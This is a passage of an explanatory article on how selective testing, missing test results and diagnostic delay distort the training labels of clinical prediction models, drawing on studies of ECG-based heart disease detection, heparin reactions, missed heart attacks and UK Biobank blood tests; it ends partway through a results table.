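Visible seizures only weakly predict hidden ones. *The yield of continuous EEG monitoring in the intensive care unit* reports nonconvulsive seizures in 52 of 202 recordings (26%) at a Saudi hospital. Of 120 patients who had arrived with a visible seizure, 36 (30%) also had nonconvulsive ones. If each recording came from a different patient, 16 of the other 82 patients (20%) had nonconvulsive seizures, and learning that a patient had a visible seizure would raise the estimated risk only from 26% to 30%.

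An event without symptoms can still be partly predictable, because risk varies with age, past illnesses and blood results. Sailer and colleagues' model found 64% of the heart injuries in its test data. Of the patients it flagged, 43% had a heart injury, compared with 28.5% of all patients in the study.

### Heart disease in an ordinary ECG

The second assumption, that anything clinicians can't see is missing from the data, is false for at least one group of conditions, structural heart disease. These are faults in the heart's valves, walls or pumping strength, and doctors confirm them with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. Pierre Elias, a cardiologist at Columbia University, led the development of EchoNext, a neural network that detects structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram. He has said that medical schools taught doctors that "you can't detect structural heart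 disease from an electrocardiogram".

The developers trained the network to predict echocardiogram results from ECGs, using paired tests from the same patients. Columbia DBMI's *AI Tool Designed To Catch Hidden Heart Disease Receives FDA Approval*, from Elias's own department, reports more than 1.2 million pairs from 230,000 patients. NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection*, from the hospital where the team works, gives the same number of patients but just over 700,000 pairs. On a set of 3,200 ECGs, EchoNext identified 77% of the structural problems, while cardiologists identified 64% on their own and 69% with help from the software.

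The team then ran EchoNext on nearly 85,000 patients who had never had an echocardiogram, without showing the results to their doctors. It flagged more than 7,500 of them, or 9%. Over the next year, 55% of the flagged patients had an echocardiogram as part of their ordinary care. Nearly three-quarters of these scans showed structural heart disease, about twice the usual rate for a first echocardiogram.

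Columbia DBMI estimates that scanning the remaining flagged patients might have found about 2,000 more cases, assuming they had the disease as often as the flagged patients whose doctors ordered a scan. Doctors presumably had reasons to order those scans, so the true number is probably lower. Not every unflagged patient had a scan, so the study's data can't show how many cases EchoNext missed. A prospective trial called SAGE is now testing whether the software improves diagnosis in the emergency department. Elias is a founder of Pathway Labs, which is bringing EchoNext to market, and the hospital has invested in it.

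*Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of EchoNext-Mini, a smaller public version of the model, on 45,878 patients from another hospital. The AUROC for any structural heart disease was 0.790, compared with 0.820 on the developers' own test data. For individual conditions, it ranged from 0.679 for a thickened wall of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, to 0.837 for poor function of the right ventricle. All of these patients had an echocardiogram within a year of the ECG, so the study doesn't measure how well the model would screen people who hadn't been referred for a scan.

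The combined category is also common, since 47.2% of Otabor and colleagues' patients had some form of structural heart disease. The model was much less useful for the rare conditions within it. Only 0.6% of patients had a moderate or large amount of fluid around the heart. For this condition, the AUROC was 0.765 but the average precision was 1.9%. An ECG contains some information about the fluid, but most patients with a high score for this condition would not have it.

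Other groups have found hidden information in ECGs. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools for the Screening of Structural and Valvular Heart* describes rECHOmmend, a model trained on more than two million ECGs that reached an AUROC of 0.91 for a similar combined category. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* describes a model that detects hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle, with an AUROC of 0.922 across hospitals in Bern, Oxford and Seoul.

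Pantelidis and colleagues describe a trial in which 1,003 older adults with no known atrial fibrillation could wear a monitoring patch for up to 30 days. The patches found atrial fibrillation in 7.6% of the people an ECG model rated as high risk and in 1.6% of those it rated as low risk. The model could therefore pick up signs of the condition from ECGs recorded in a normal rhythm, but more than 90% of the high-risk group had no episode during monitoring.

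Some of the information these models get from an ECG is the patient's age, which the record already contains. Pantelidis and colleagues list an atrial fibrillation model with an AUROC of 0.88 in an ordinary mix of patients, but only 0.76 when patients with and without the condition were matched for age and sex. Comparing these models with one that uses age and other basic data would show how much an ECG adds.

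EchoNext was possible because the hospitals already had both an ECG and an echocardiogram on file for a very large number of patients, since echocardiograms are common and harmless. They had also stored the full ECG signal, which a weak or thickened heart muscle can alter. Far less data is available for the heparin reaction and porphyria. Larsen and colleagues had only 111 confirmed cases, and the Oregon team had 30. If a model trained on so few cases fails, its builders can't tell whether the routine data lack the needed information or the model had too few cases to learn from.

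### When only some patients have the special test

Model builders can also use the special test as an input. This raises the limit for patients who have had the test, but the result is missing for the rest. In *Selection and Collider Restriction Bias Due to Predictor Availability in Prognostic Models*, Delord (2026) examines this problem in the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, which estimates the chance that a person with chronic kidney disease will develop kidney failure within two or five years. The common version uses age, sex, a blood test of how well the kidneys filter, and a urine test for the protein albumin. In a pooled analysis of more than three million patients, 81.3% had the blood test but only 47.4% had the urine test.

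Researchers who develop or check such a model on past records usually keep only the patients with all the inputs, and these may not be typical. A doctor may order the urine test because the blood test looks bad or because something else, such as diabetes, worries them. A tested patient with a good blood result probably had some other reason for the test, so good blood results go together with other risks among tested patients, even if they don't in the wider population. A model trained on this group will therefore understate how reassuring a good result is. Statisticians call this collider bias, and Delord warns that it can distort the weights of all the inputs.

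Model builders often fill in missing test results with plausible values, which statisticians call imputation. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical routine data. Doctors order a blood test for the 500 who look most unwell at the bedside, but the record doesn't include how the patients looked. The test is abnormal in 40% of the tested patients and would be abnormal in only 10% of the others. The risk of death is 20% with an abnormal result and 5% with a normal one, so the average risk is 11% in the tested group and 6.5% in the untested group. If a model builder fills in the missing results by copying the pattern in the tested group, 40% of the untested patients will be given abnormal results, and the model will predict a risk of 11% for the untested group too.

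The builder would have made the same error by leaving out the test and applying the tested group's 11% to everyone. In *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (2026), Delord proves that the two errors are always equal when the filled-in values follow the pattern in tested patients. Imputation lets the builder calculate a score for everyone, but it doesn't remove the error and makes it harder to see.

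Delord studied 11,362 intensive care stays. Doctors measured lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen, in 50.6% of them. Of the patients with a lactate test, 18.4% died in hospital, compared with 10.3% of the rest. A model built from the tested patients' routine data predicted that 12.3% of the untested patients would die, about 2 percentage points too many. Filling in the missing lactate values and adding lactate to the model gave almost the same error.

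The error depends on why doctors order the test. If they order it based only on data the model already uses, its predictions for untested patients are unbiased, however strongly those data influence the decision. In the intensive care data, doctors were also more likely to measure lactate in patients on a ventilator, and the model did not take ventilator use into account. Among patients with a lactate test, 78% were on a ventilator, compared with 44% of the others.

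Knowing the true test results of untested patients might not remove the error in their predictions. In one of Delord's simulations, predictions for these patients were 5.25 percentage points too high, and supplying their real results reduced the error only to 2.79 points. Some error remained because doctors also chose whom to test based on other factors, which held information about the outcome that the test did not.

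Delord could measure these errors because hospitals record deaths whether or not anyone ordered a lactate test. When only a special test reveals an event, the records of untested patients lack the outcome as well as the predictor, so nobody can measure the errors this way.

Some builders instead let the model use the fact that a test was not done as information. Sailer and colleagues replaced missing values with the code −999 in most of their models for this reason. This can improve accuracy on past records, because ordering a test is a sign that the doctor was concerned. But it is a form of label leakage if the aim is to find patients whom no one suspects. If nobody suspects the heparin reaction, the patient has no antibody result, and a model that has learned to treat a missing result as reassuring will lower her risk score.

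## Selective testing: labels only for patients someone chose to test

A patient labeled "no" in the training data may have had a lung clot or a heparin reaction that nobody looked for. Selective testing gives true labels only for the tested patients, so the remaining labels are guesses.

Computer scientists call these selective labels. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) uses the term for any data in which someone's decision determines which true labels are known. The decision can also be about treatment. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes the same problem after cardiac arrest, where once doctors withdraw life support, nobody can find out whether the patient would have recovered.

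### Recorded risk and true risk

Suppose 10,000 patients have the same routine data and 100 of them have the event. If doctors test 80 of those 100 and record the result, the database contains 80 diagnoses among 10,000 patients, or 0.8%. Assuming that the test makes no errors,

recorded risk = true risk × detection probability

and in this case 0.8% = 1% × 80%. Chang and Wiens write the relation for a single patient, as the true label (1 or 0) multiplied by 1 if the patient had the test and by 0 if not. Sharvit and Mandel (2026), in *Dynamic Amplification of Risk-Estimate Bias Through Differential Detection*, use a broader second factor, which also covers access to care, coding and reporting.

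The detection probability can be much higher than the share of patients tested. A hospital may test 2% of its patients and still detect 40% of the events, because doctors don't choose patients at random.

If the detection probability is the same for everyone, missed cases don't change how patients rank by risk. In the last section's example, 10,000 patients had a 3% risk and 90,000 had a 0.2% risk. With 40% detection in both groups, the recorded risks are 1.2% and 0.08%. The high-risk group's recorded risk is still 15 times the other group's, so a model trained on the records ranks the patients exactly as it would with perfect labels. But its predicted risks are too low, and a hospital that flags every patient with a risk of 2% or more would flag nobody. Dividing all the scores by 0.4 would fix this, but the hospital can't know the detection probability without testing some patients whom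 nobody suspected.

The ranking of patients by risk also stays the same if doctors are more likely to detect the event in higher-risk patients, because multiplying a larger risk by a larger detection probability gives a larger recorded risk. The ranking can change if doctors are less likely to detect the event in those patients.

Suppose two groups of 10,000 patients are at risk of leg clots. Group A patients are awake and can report leg pain. Group B patients are sedated, so their risk is higher, but they can't report any symptoms.

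| | Group A (awake) | Group B (sedated) |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 1% | 1.5% |
| Patients with a clot | 100 | 150 |
| Detection probability | 80% | 30% |
| Recorded diagnoses | 80 | 45 |
| Recorded risk | 0.8% | 0.45% |
| Undiagnosed cases | 20 | 105 |

A model trained on these records ranks the awake patients above the sedated ones, which reverses the true order of risk. This happens whenever the ratio of the detection probabilities (here 80 / 30, or about 2.7) is larger than the ratio of the true risks (1.5). More records from the same hospital would not correct the order. If the hospital used the model to find undiagnosed clots, it would scan the wrong group, because an extra scan is about five times as likely to find a clot in a sedated patient as in an awake one.

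Uneven detection can also make a trait look like a risk factor when it has no effect on true risk. Sharvit and Mandel show that if two groups have equal true risk, the ratio of their recorded risks equals the ratio of their detection probabilities. Their main example is prostate cancer. The American Cancer Society recommends that men discuss screening at 50, or at 45 if a father or brother had the disease before 65. Many prostate cancers cause no symptoms, so men who get more tests get more diagnoses. A family history may well raise the true risk, but part of its apparent effect comes from the extra screening. The relative's diagnosis may also have depended on whether he was tested.

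Their formulas show how large the distortion can be. Suppose a recurring condition affects 10% of people in a year if they didn't have it the year before and 20% if they did, so recent history doubles the risk. If doctors detect 40% of all episodes, recent history appears to multiply the risk by only 1.87, because some people with no recorded episode did have one. If doctors watch people with a recorded episode more closely and detect 80% of their new episodes, it appears to multiply the risk by about 3.75.

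Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues studied a urine test for chronic kidney disease in English records. The odds of having the test within six months were about ten times higher for patients with diabetes. If doctors tested 5% of patients without diabetes, that would mean testing about 35% of those with it. Doctors have a good reason for this, since diabetes damages the kidneys. But the researchers estimate that if doctors had tested patients without diabetes as often as those with it, they would have diagnosed 55% more of them than a standard model predicted. Nobody went back and tested these patients, so the estimate relies on assumptions about how the disease progresses and when doctors test for it.

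### Counting untested patients as negative

*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) reports that many models for sepsis and hospital-acquired infections count patients with no positive test on file as negative. Builders do this because a model trained only on tested patients might apply only to them, and they are often a small share of the hospital's patients.

The labels then reflect both whether the patient had the event and whether a doctor looked for it. A model trained on them can't separate the two, so it can give patients high scores for having the features that prompt doctors to order the test. It may predict future recorded diagnoses well, but it mostly flags patients whom doctors would have tested anyway. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, warned that badly measured outcomes can cause algorithms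 to reproduce and even magnify the health system's errors. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) found that training on measured blood results instead of recorded diagnoses changed which people a model selected for testing.

Label leakage makes this worse, because the labels reward the model for using any sign of a doctor's suspicion among its inputs.

### Training only on tested patients

An alternative is to drop the untested patients, so that every remaining label comes from a test result. The model then estimates risk for patients whom a doctor decided to test, rather than for all patients with the same data.

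Suppose 1,000 patients have identical routine data. Doctors test the 100 who look worrying at the bedside and find the event in 20. The other 900 look well, and nine of them have the event. The true risk for a patient with these data is 29 in 1,000, or 2.9%. A model that counts untested patients as negative predicts 2%. A model trained only on tested patients predicts 20%, which is about seven times the true risk for the whole group and 20 times the risk for the untested patients.

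Chang and Wiens explain that training on tested patients gives the right answer for everyone only when tested and untested patients with the same recorded data have the same risk. This holds if doctors decide whom to test using only information that the model also has, and it fails when they act on something the record omits, such as how the patient looks.

Every kind of patient must also have some chance of being tested. Doctors often follow sharp rules, testing everyone with a certain symptom and nobody without it. Then the training data contain no labels for patients without the symptom, and the model's predictions for them are guesses based on patients who have it. Chang and Wiens propose a method for using the untested patients' data, but note that it can't learn anything about patients who have no chance of being tested.

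None of this matters if the model is only for patients whom doctors already suspect of having the condition. *A machine-learning model for reducing misdiagnosis in heparin-induced thrombocytopenia* (Nilius, Cuker and colleagues, 2022) is a good example. Its patients came from the same study as the group that Larsen and colleagues analysed. Hospitals in Switzerland, Germany and the United States enrolled consecutive adults with a suspected heparin reaction, meaning that a clinician had ordered an antibody test, applied the clinical score or asked a specialist for advice.

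The researchers then ran the functional test, their reference test, on samples from all 1,393 patients they analysed, regardless of clinical score or antibody result. It was positive in 119 (8.5%). Testing everyone avoided a second round of selective testing. Almost half of the patients had a low clinical score, and under the guidelines most of them would have had no further tests. If the researchers had taken their labels from ordinary care, the patients with a low score who did have the reaction would have counted as negative.

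The team also chose not to have an expert panel decide who had the reaction. The panel would have judged by the same clinical signs that the model uses as inputs, so the labels would have partly repeated the inputs.

The final model uses six inputs: the antibody result, the lowest platelet count, the type of heparin, a blood marker of inflammation, the timing of the platelet drop and whether the patient has another possible cause for it. Its AUROC was 0.99 on the quarter of patients set aside for testing. With one widely used antibody test, it detected 25 of 26 cases with 16 false alarms. The recommended procedure, the clinical score followed by the same antibody test, detected 21 of the 26, also with 16 false alarms. Because there were only 26 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the model's sensitivity is wide, from 80% to 100%. Larsen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that studies in other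 settings were still under way.

The model works well for patients whose doctors suspect a reaction to heparin, but it can't find the patients whose reaction nobody suspects. Those patients have no antibody result, which is the model's most important input. Larsen and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.977 for the antibody test alone and 0.813 for the clinical score, so most of the model's accuracy comes from a test that doctors order only when they already suspect the reaction.

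If a hospital ran the antibody test on everyone who receives heparin, and 1% of them had the reaction, only about 16% of the model's alerts would be right, compared with 61% among suspected patients. This calculation assumes that the model keeps its sensitivity of 96% and specificity of 95%, but the study didn't examine whether the test and the model work equally well in patients who look healthy. Nilius and colleagues state that their model is not a screening tool for unselected patients.

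### Groups that doctors test at different rates

Detection can differ between women and men, between Black and white patients, or between hospitals. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens use "disparate censorship" to mean that doctors test one group at a higher rate than another, and "undertesting" to mean that they test patients in one group less often than patients in another group who have the same risk.

Disparate censorship and undertesting can occur separately. Suppose doctors test half of all high-risk patients and a tenth of the rest, and that 40% of older patients and 10% of younger ones are at high risk. They will test 26% of older patients and 14% of younger ones. This is disparate censorship without undertesting, because age plays no part in the decision to test. If doctors instead tested 14% of both groups, the rates would match, but some older patients would get fewer tests than younger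 patients with the same risk.

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens then asked when a model trained on such data, with untested patients counted as negative, ranks patients worse in one group than in another. They compared the AUROC within each group. They also compared the chance that a case in one group outranks a non-case in the other, which should be the same in both directions. Three settings gave different answers:

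| How the groups differ | No gap in ranking | Gap in ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all: same mix of patients, same risk for the same data | Always, even with undertesting | Never |
| One group has more high-risk patients | Doctors miss no cases, or undertest only the lower-risk group | Doctors undertest the higher-risk group and miss cases |
| The same data mean different risks in each group | Doctors give each sign its correct relative weight within each group, even if they test one group more readily | Doctors weigh the signs wrongly for a group |

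In the first setting, the model cannot distinguish the groups, so any error in its scores affects both equally, but the undertested group still gets fewer diagnoses. In the second, most cases are in the higher-risk group, so undertesting that group removes more of the positive labels than undertesting the other. Heart attacks are an example of the third. Women and men may have different symptoms, and if doctors look for the symptoms typical of men, they will miss the women whose symptoms are most typical of women.

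The researchers checked this with simulated patients, each with ten inputs that completely determined whether the patient had the event. They trained one model on the true labels and another on the labels left after selective testing, then scored both against the true labels. The gap between the groups widened as they undertested the higher-risk group more severely. When they undertested only the lower-risk group, the gap in AUROC never exceeded 0.01, even when doctors missed nearly all of that group's cases. In the third setting, the gap grew as the signs of disease in the two groups became less alike.

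These results depend partly on simplifying assumptions. In the simulations, the inputs reveal the event perfectly and doctors test everyone above a fixed level of risk. Routine data are far less informative about a lung clot or a hidden seizure. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens acknowledge that it is unclear how far their assumptions hold in practice, so the "no gap" column is best read as a list of special cases.

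*Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared emergency visits by Black and white patients at a hospital in Boston and another in Michigan. Before adjustment, 69.6% of white patients and 60.5% of Black patients in Boston had a complete blood count. Pairing visits by patients of the same age, sex, main complaint and triage score (a nurse's rating of urgency) reduced the gap from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7. Blood cultures, which detect infections in the bloodstream, were done for 10.3% of white patients and 9.5% of Black patients. Troponin tests differed in the opposite direction, at 17.2% of white patients and 19.3% of Black patients. The Michigan results were similar.

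If detection differed by the same proportion as blood cultures, the recorded risk of infection would be about 8% too low for Black patients relative to white patients. That would change the ranking only of patients whose true risks were close. This distortion is small compared with the tenfold odds for diabetes and kidney tests, but it could affect many patients, and the difference may be larger for particular conditions than the average across all visits.

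Strokes may be one of those conditions. Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, estimate that Florida emergency departments are about twice as likely to miss a stroke in Black patients, mostly because doctors test them less often. They identified missed strokes from patients' later records, which can show that an earlier visit was for a stroke. Even a doubled miss rate may have little effect on recorded risk. If two groups had the same true risk and doctors missed 5% of strokes in one and 10% in the other, they would detect 95% and 90%, and the recorded risks would differ by only about 5%.

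### When scores decide who gets tested

Once a hospital uses a model to choose whom to test, the model's errors can affect the data used to build the next model. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens describe a loop in which doctors undertest a group and model builders count the untested patients as negative. The model then underestimates the group's risk, and doctors who follow it test the group even less.

In the example of the awake and sedated patients, a model trained on a hospital's records scores the awake group at 0.8% and the sedated group at 0.45%. The hospital offers scans to patients who score above 0.5%. Detection might then rise from 80% to 90% in the awake patients and fall from 30% to 20% in the sedated ones, because doctors take a low score as a reason not to scan. The hospital would now record 90 clots in the awake group and 30 in the sedated group. A model retrained on these records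 would put the awake patients at three times the risk of the sedated ones, up from 1.8 times. The new labels would appear to confirm the old scores, even though the hospital found fewer clots in total, 120 instead of 125.

Such a loop can arise without software. In Sharvit and Mandel's analysis, a doctor who tests people more often because of their recorded history creates one, since each new diagnosis adds to that history. A recorded diagnosis can also lead to less testing. Early in the covid-19 pandemic, many people thought a second infection soon after the first was unlikely, so a recorded infection could make another test seem unnecessary and leave reinfections unrecorded.

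Sharvit and Mandel study the loop with mathematics and simulated data. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens describe it as a danger but do not model it, and neither team observed it in a working hospital. The loop's strength would depend on how closely doctors follow the scores. If doctors test everyone they would have tested anyway and use the model only to add patients, detection can't fall in any group, though it may rise more in some groups than in others.

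### Missed heart attacks in 246,265 emergency visits

Untested patients have no test results, but some of those with a serious condition will soon get visibly worse. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) used this deterioration to study how doctors test for heart attacks. Their data covered 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a large, highly ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015.

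The researchers defined a heart attack as a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. No test in the emergency department can confirm one, so doctors have to thread an instrument into the arteries and inject dye, or first do a stress test, which monitors the heart while it works hard. Doctors did one or both in about 3% of visits. The researchers counted a test as positive if the patient then had a stent (a tube that holds the artery open) or bypass surgery, as 14.6% of tested patients did.

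The researchers trained a model on 16,405 variables available at the start of each visit to predict the results of tests that doctors had ordered. The model worked well for patients who had been tested. Among those whose data had been set aside from training, 1% of tests were positive in the tenth of patients with the lowest predicted risk and 55% in the tenth with the highest.

The model's predictions for untested patients were far too high. The set-aside data contained 266 positive tests. If the predictions were right, testing the high-risk patients whom doctors had not tested would produce 2,738 more, about ten times as many. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible and looked for the cause in information that doctors had and the model lacked. They added ECG tracings, which were available for some patients, to the model. Predicted risk fell for 97.5% of the patients with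 ECG data, and for all of the highest-risk untested patients. Doctors had apparently seen reassuring ECGs and decided against a test.

As in the earlier bedside example, real patients whom doctors test can look the same in the record as those they don't, but have very different risks. Adding the ECG removed part of the difference, but the records also lacked other information doctors could use, such as X-rays, what the patient said and how the patient looked.

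The researchers therefore used the model only to sort patients into risk groups, then counted their adverse events within 30 days of the visit. An adverse event was a late diagnosis of a blockage or of heart damage, confirmed by a blood test; a dangerous heart rhythm; or death. Common clinical rules recommend considering a test if the risk of such an event is above 2%.

Among all eligible untested patients, the adverse event rate was 1.1%, so testing everyone would have made no sense. But the rate was 15.6% in the model's top risk group, which held only 0.15% of the untested patients, and 6.8% in the next group, which held another 0.75%. If doctors had skipped the test because they correctly judged these patients safe, few of them would have had adverse events.

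Doctors might instead have recognised the danger and decided that a patient was too frail for treatment. To check this, the researchers looked at patients who had not had an ECG, which is cheap, harmless and routine for anyone with a suspected heart problem. In the highest of four risk groups, 27% of the untested patients had no ECG, and 4.3% of those had an adverse event. This is lower than the 7.5% for the whole group, so doctors did have information that the model lacked. But the rate is still more than twice the 2% threshold, although these patients' doctors seem not to have suspected a heart problem.

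Adverse events are an imperfect substitute for a test result. The hospital's data include deaths wherever they happened, but other events only if the patient came back to the same health system, so the counts are probably too low. But some events may have come from a blockage that formed after the visit.

The study's other approach relies on differences between staff, an idea that *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* credits to Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017). Some triage teams send more patients towards testing than others. On a Monday evening, for example, a patient in the highest risk group had a 19.9% chance of a test on the shifts that tested most and a 16.8% chance on those that tested least. Which team a patient meets depends mostly on arrival time, and patients on high-testing and low-testing shifts were nearly identical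 in age, sex, income and predicted risk, so comparing the shifts is a little like comparing two arms of a randomised trial.

On average, patients on high-testing shifts did no better, but high-risk patients did. The researchers estimated that moving the riskiest fifth of patients to the quarter of shifts that tested most would cut their death rate over the next year by 2.5 percentage points, from 7.7%. The effect is large, but its exact size is uncertain because testing differed only modestly between shifts and a good triage team might help patients in other ways too. If better teams explained the whole result, though, we would expect low-risk patients to benefit as well, and they didn't. The comparison also gives no information about patients whom no shift would test.

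Mullainathan and Obermeyer concluded that doctors test some patients unnecessarily and fail to test others who need it. They estimated that 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved, and that the number of high-risk patients who should have been tested but weren't was equal to 61% of the number tested. They found a similar pattern in insurance records of 4.4 million emergency visits by Medicare patients, although those records contain no ECGs or laboratory results.

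They also found that patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than other patients with the same predicted risk. Chest pain does raise the risk of a blockage, but it raises the chance of a test by more than that risk justifies. If a model were trained with every untested patient counted as negative, this extra testing would make chest pain look more predictive of a blockage than it is. The model would score patients with chest pain too high and patients whose blockage causes only weakness or nausea too low.

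### Do doctors already test the right people?

Model builders can defend counting untested patients as negative by arguing that doctors test the patients who need it. If so, nearly all untested patients really are negative, and nearly all the labels are correct.

When an event is rare, nearly all the labels can be correct even though most patients who have the event are labelled "no". In the hospital with 100,000 admissions, suppose doctors test 2,000 patients and find the 200 recorded cases, a yield of 10%. The other 300 cases are among the 98,000 untested patients, a rate of 0.3%. The doctors chose well, since the tested patients are about 33 times as likely to have the event. The label "no" is right for 99.7% of the untested patients, but it is wrong for 300 of the 500 patients who have the event, and those 500 are the only examples from which a model could learn what the event looks like.

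Studies that tested everyone found that doctors hadn't suspected most leg clots in trauma patients and that most heart injuries after surgery caused no symptoms. Doctors can't choose the right patients to test if those patients look like everyone else. Some of these events are mild, however, so missing them may do less harm than one would expect from the percentages.

A better defence is that a model trained on the records will still rank patients correctly when doctors miss some cases, as long as they test patients in order of risk, because detection is then highest where the risk is highest. The heart attack study partly supports this, because doctors did test high-risk patients more often than low-risk ones. But they tested only 38% of patients in the highest of five risk groups, and they gave chest pain too much weight. Missing ECGs probably made some untested patients look riskier than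 they were, so doctors may have followed the order of risk more closely than the model's estimates indicate.

If doctors judge risk perfectly and test only patients above a certain risk, the patients below it will have no recorded cases, whether their true risk is 2% or 0.01%. A model trained on those records can't learn to rank these patients, who are the ones a hospital would want to rank when looking for undiagnosed cases.

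Whether doctors test the right people is easier to check for some events than for others. A patient with an untreated blockage in the heart may return within weeks or die, and either outcome leaves a record. A missed seizure without convulsions may show up only as confusion, and a missed porphyria attack only as another visit for abdominal pain. A hospital can find out how many of these less visible events its doctors miss only by testing patients whom nobody suspects of having them.

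## Diagnostic delay: labels that arrive late

Doctors often diagnose an event hours, days or even years after it began. Even if the diagnosis is correct, the training labels for the time between onset and diagnosis can therefore be wrong.

### One patient, five mornings

Suppose an event begins on the afternoon of day 2 of a patient's hospital stay. A doctor first suspects it on the evening of day 4, orders the reference test and starts a drug as a precaution. The result goes into the record on the afternoon of day 5, so the diagnostic delay is three days.

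The hospital wants a model that warns at eight each morning if a patient has the event or will develop it within 24 hours. The builders use this patient's stay as training data and label a morning "yes" only if a diagnosis is recorded in the next 24 hours.

| Morning | Event at 8 a.m. | Correct answer | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Not begun | No | No |
| Day 2 | Begins that afternoon | Yes | No |
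| Day 3 | Present | Yes | No |
| Day 4 | Present | Yes | No |
| Day 5 | Present, and a doctor suspects it | Yes | Yes |

Delay causes three errors here. First, the labels for days 2, 3 and 4 are wrong, so the model learns to treat early signs of the event as harmless. Suppose 1,000 mornings show a slight fall in a blood count, which is an early sign, and the patient has the event on 100 of them. If doctors record the diagnosis within 24 hours on only 10 of those 100, the model learns a risk of 1% when the true risk is 10%. Another 1,000 mornings show a steep fall, which is a late sign. The patient has the event on 300 of them, and doctors record the diagnosis within 24 hours on 240, so the model learns a risk of 24% when the true risk is 30%. The late sign carries three times the risk of the early one, but the model scores it 24 times as high. As with untested patients, recorded risk is true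 risk multiplied by detection probability, which here is the chance that an event is diagnosed within 24 hours.

The second error is that the only "yes" seems to describe a future clot, although the patient has had the clot for almost three days. If the model raises an alert on the morning of day 5, a test on past records will count the alert as a prediction made several hours ahead. A doctor who believed this might give a low dose of a drug to prevent a clot when the patient already needs the full dose to treat one.

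The third error is label leakage. On the morning of day 5, the inputs include the test and the drug that the doctor ordered the evening before. Suppose 200 of 100,000 patient-mornings are labelled "yes", and a doctor had already ordered the reference test on 160 of those 200 and on 1,000 of the rest. A model that only checks for the order has a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 99% and an AUROC of about 0.90, but doctors learn nothing new from it. If the builders leave out every morning that follows an order, the same model has an AUROC of 0.5.

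A longer prediction window reduces the first error. With a 72-hour window, the mornings of days 3, 4 and 5 all get the label "yes". But the model then predicts whether someone will record the diagnosis within three days, and its labels don't separate patients who already have the event from those who will develop it in two days.

Model builders usually can't move the labels back to the start of the event, because the record doesn't show when it started. Testing every patient repeatedly narrows the start to between the last negative result and the first positive one. The daily troponin tests after surgery that Devereaux and colleagues analysed could date most heart injuries to within about a day, but hospitals rarely repeat scans or EEGs that often.

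### Blood tests for 186,449 people

To measure diagnostic delay, researchers need to test people whether or not a doctor suspects disease. The research project UK Biobank did this when it took blood from its participants as they enrolled between 2006 and 2010. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and their co-authors studied the 186,449 participants whose primary care records covered at least the year before enrolment.

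The researchers looked for blood values in the disease range for diabetes, kidney disease and anaemia. They used HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous few months, for diabetes, and haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, for anaemia. Kidney disease required two separate blood markers to show reduced function. They then searched each person's records for a diagnosis or a relevant prescription.

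| | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a disease-range value | 6,663 | 1,967 | 7,600 |
| Of these, no record of the condition | 1,245 (19%) | 628 (32%) | 4,694 (62%) |
| Of those without a record, diagnosis recorded within five years | 81% | 55% | 31% |

A lack of tests explains little of this delay. Between 85% and 97% of the people without a recorded diagnosis had the same kind of test again in primary care. Within a year of the first abnormal result there, doctors recorded diabetes in 81% of patients, but kidney disease in only 37% and anaemia in 38%. Many of the remaining patients had a second abnormal result at least 90 days later, but within a year of that result, doctors recorded kidney disease in only 36% and anaemia in 24%.

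Doctors may have decided that a borderline value didn't need a diagnosis. The anaemia figures partly support this, because 23% of people just below the threshold had a recorded diagnosis within five years, compared with 54% of those furthest below it. But nearly half of the most severe group still had no recorded diagnosis after five years. A model trained on the records is given a negative label for all of these undiagnosed people, whatever the doctor's reason.

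A survey on a single day also finds more slow diagnoses than quick ones. If doctors diagnose half of new cases after one month and half after five years, the slow cases will outnumber the quick ones 60 to 1 among people waiting for a diagnosis on any given day. The five-year figures therefore make the delay for a typical new case look longer than it is. They are still the right figures for case finding, because a search covers the people undiagnosed on that day.

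#### New diagnoses of old disease

The blood samples also show how often a condition is already present before its diagnosis is recorded. In the first year after enrolment, doctors recorded diabetes for the first time in 866 participants. Of these, 48% already had a diabetes-range value at enrolment, and another 26% had a value just below the threshold. The share with a diabetes-range value at enrolment fell to 29% for diagnoses in the second year, 13% for years two to five and 4% for years five to eight.

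The second error is therefore worst when the prediction window is short. A model that predicts new diabetes diagnoses over one year is detecting existing disease in about half of its cases, compared with about 23% over five years. Hospital models often use windows of hours or days. The diabetes percentages don't apply to clots or seizures, which develop much faster, but the pattern should be similar wherever doctors take longer than the window to diagnose a condition.

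#### What the delay costs a model

Jeong and colleagues then trained models for case finding. All the models used the same information from before enrolment, such as age, diagnosis codes and doctor visits, and none used the enrolment blood results as inputs. They differed only in their training labels. One model learned from recorded diagnoses and another from the blood results of people without a diagnosis. The researchers tested both on people with no recorded diagnosis whose data they had set aside, and counted the cases among the 10% with the highest scores.

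| Tests needed to find one case | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing people at random | 133 | 269 | 33 |
| Model trained on recorded diagnoses | 66 | 76 | 15 |
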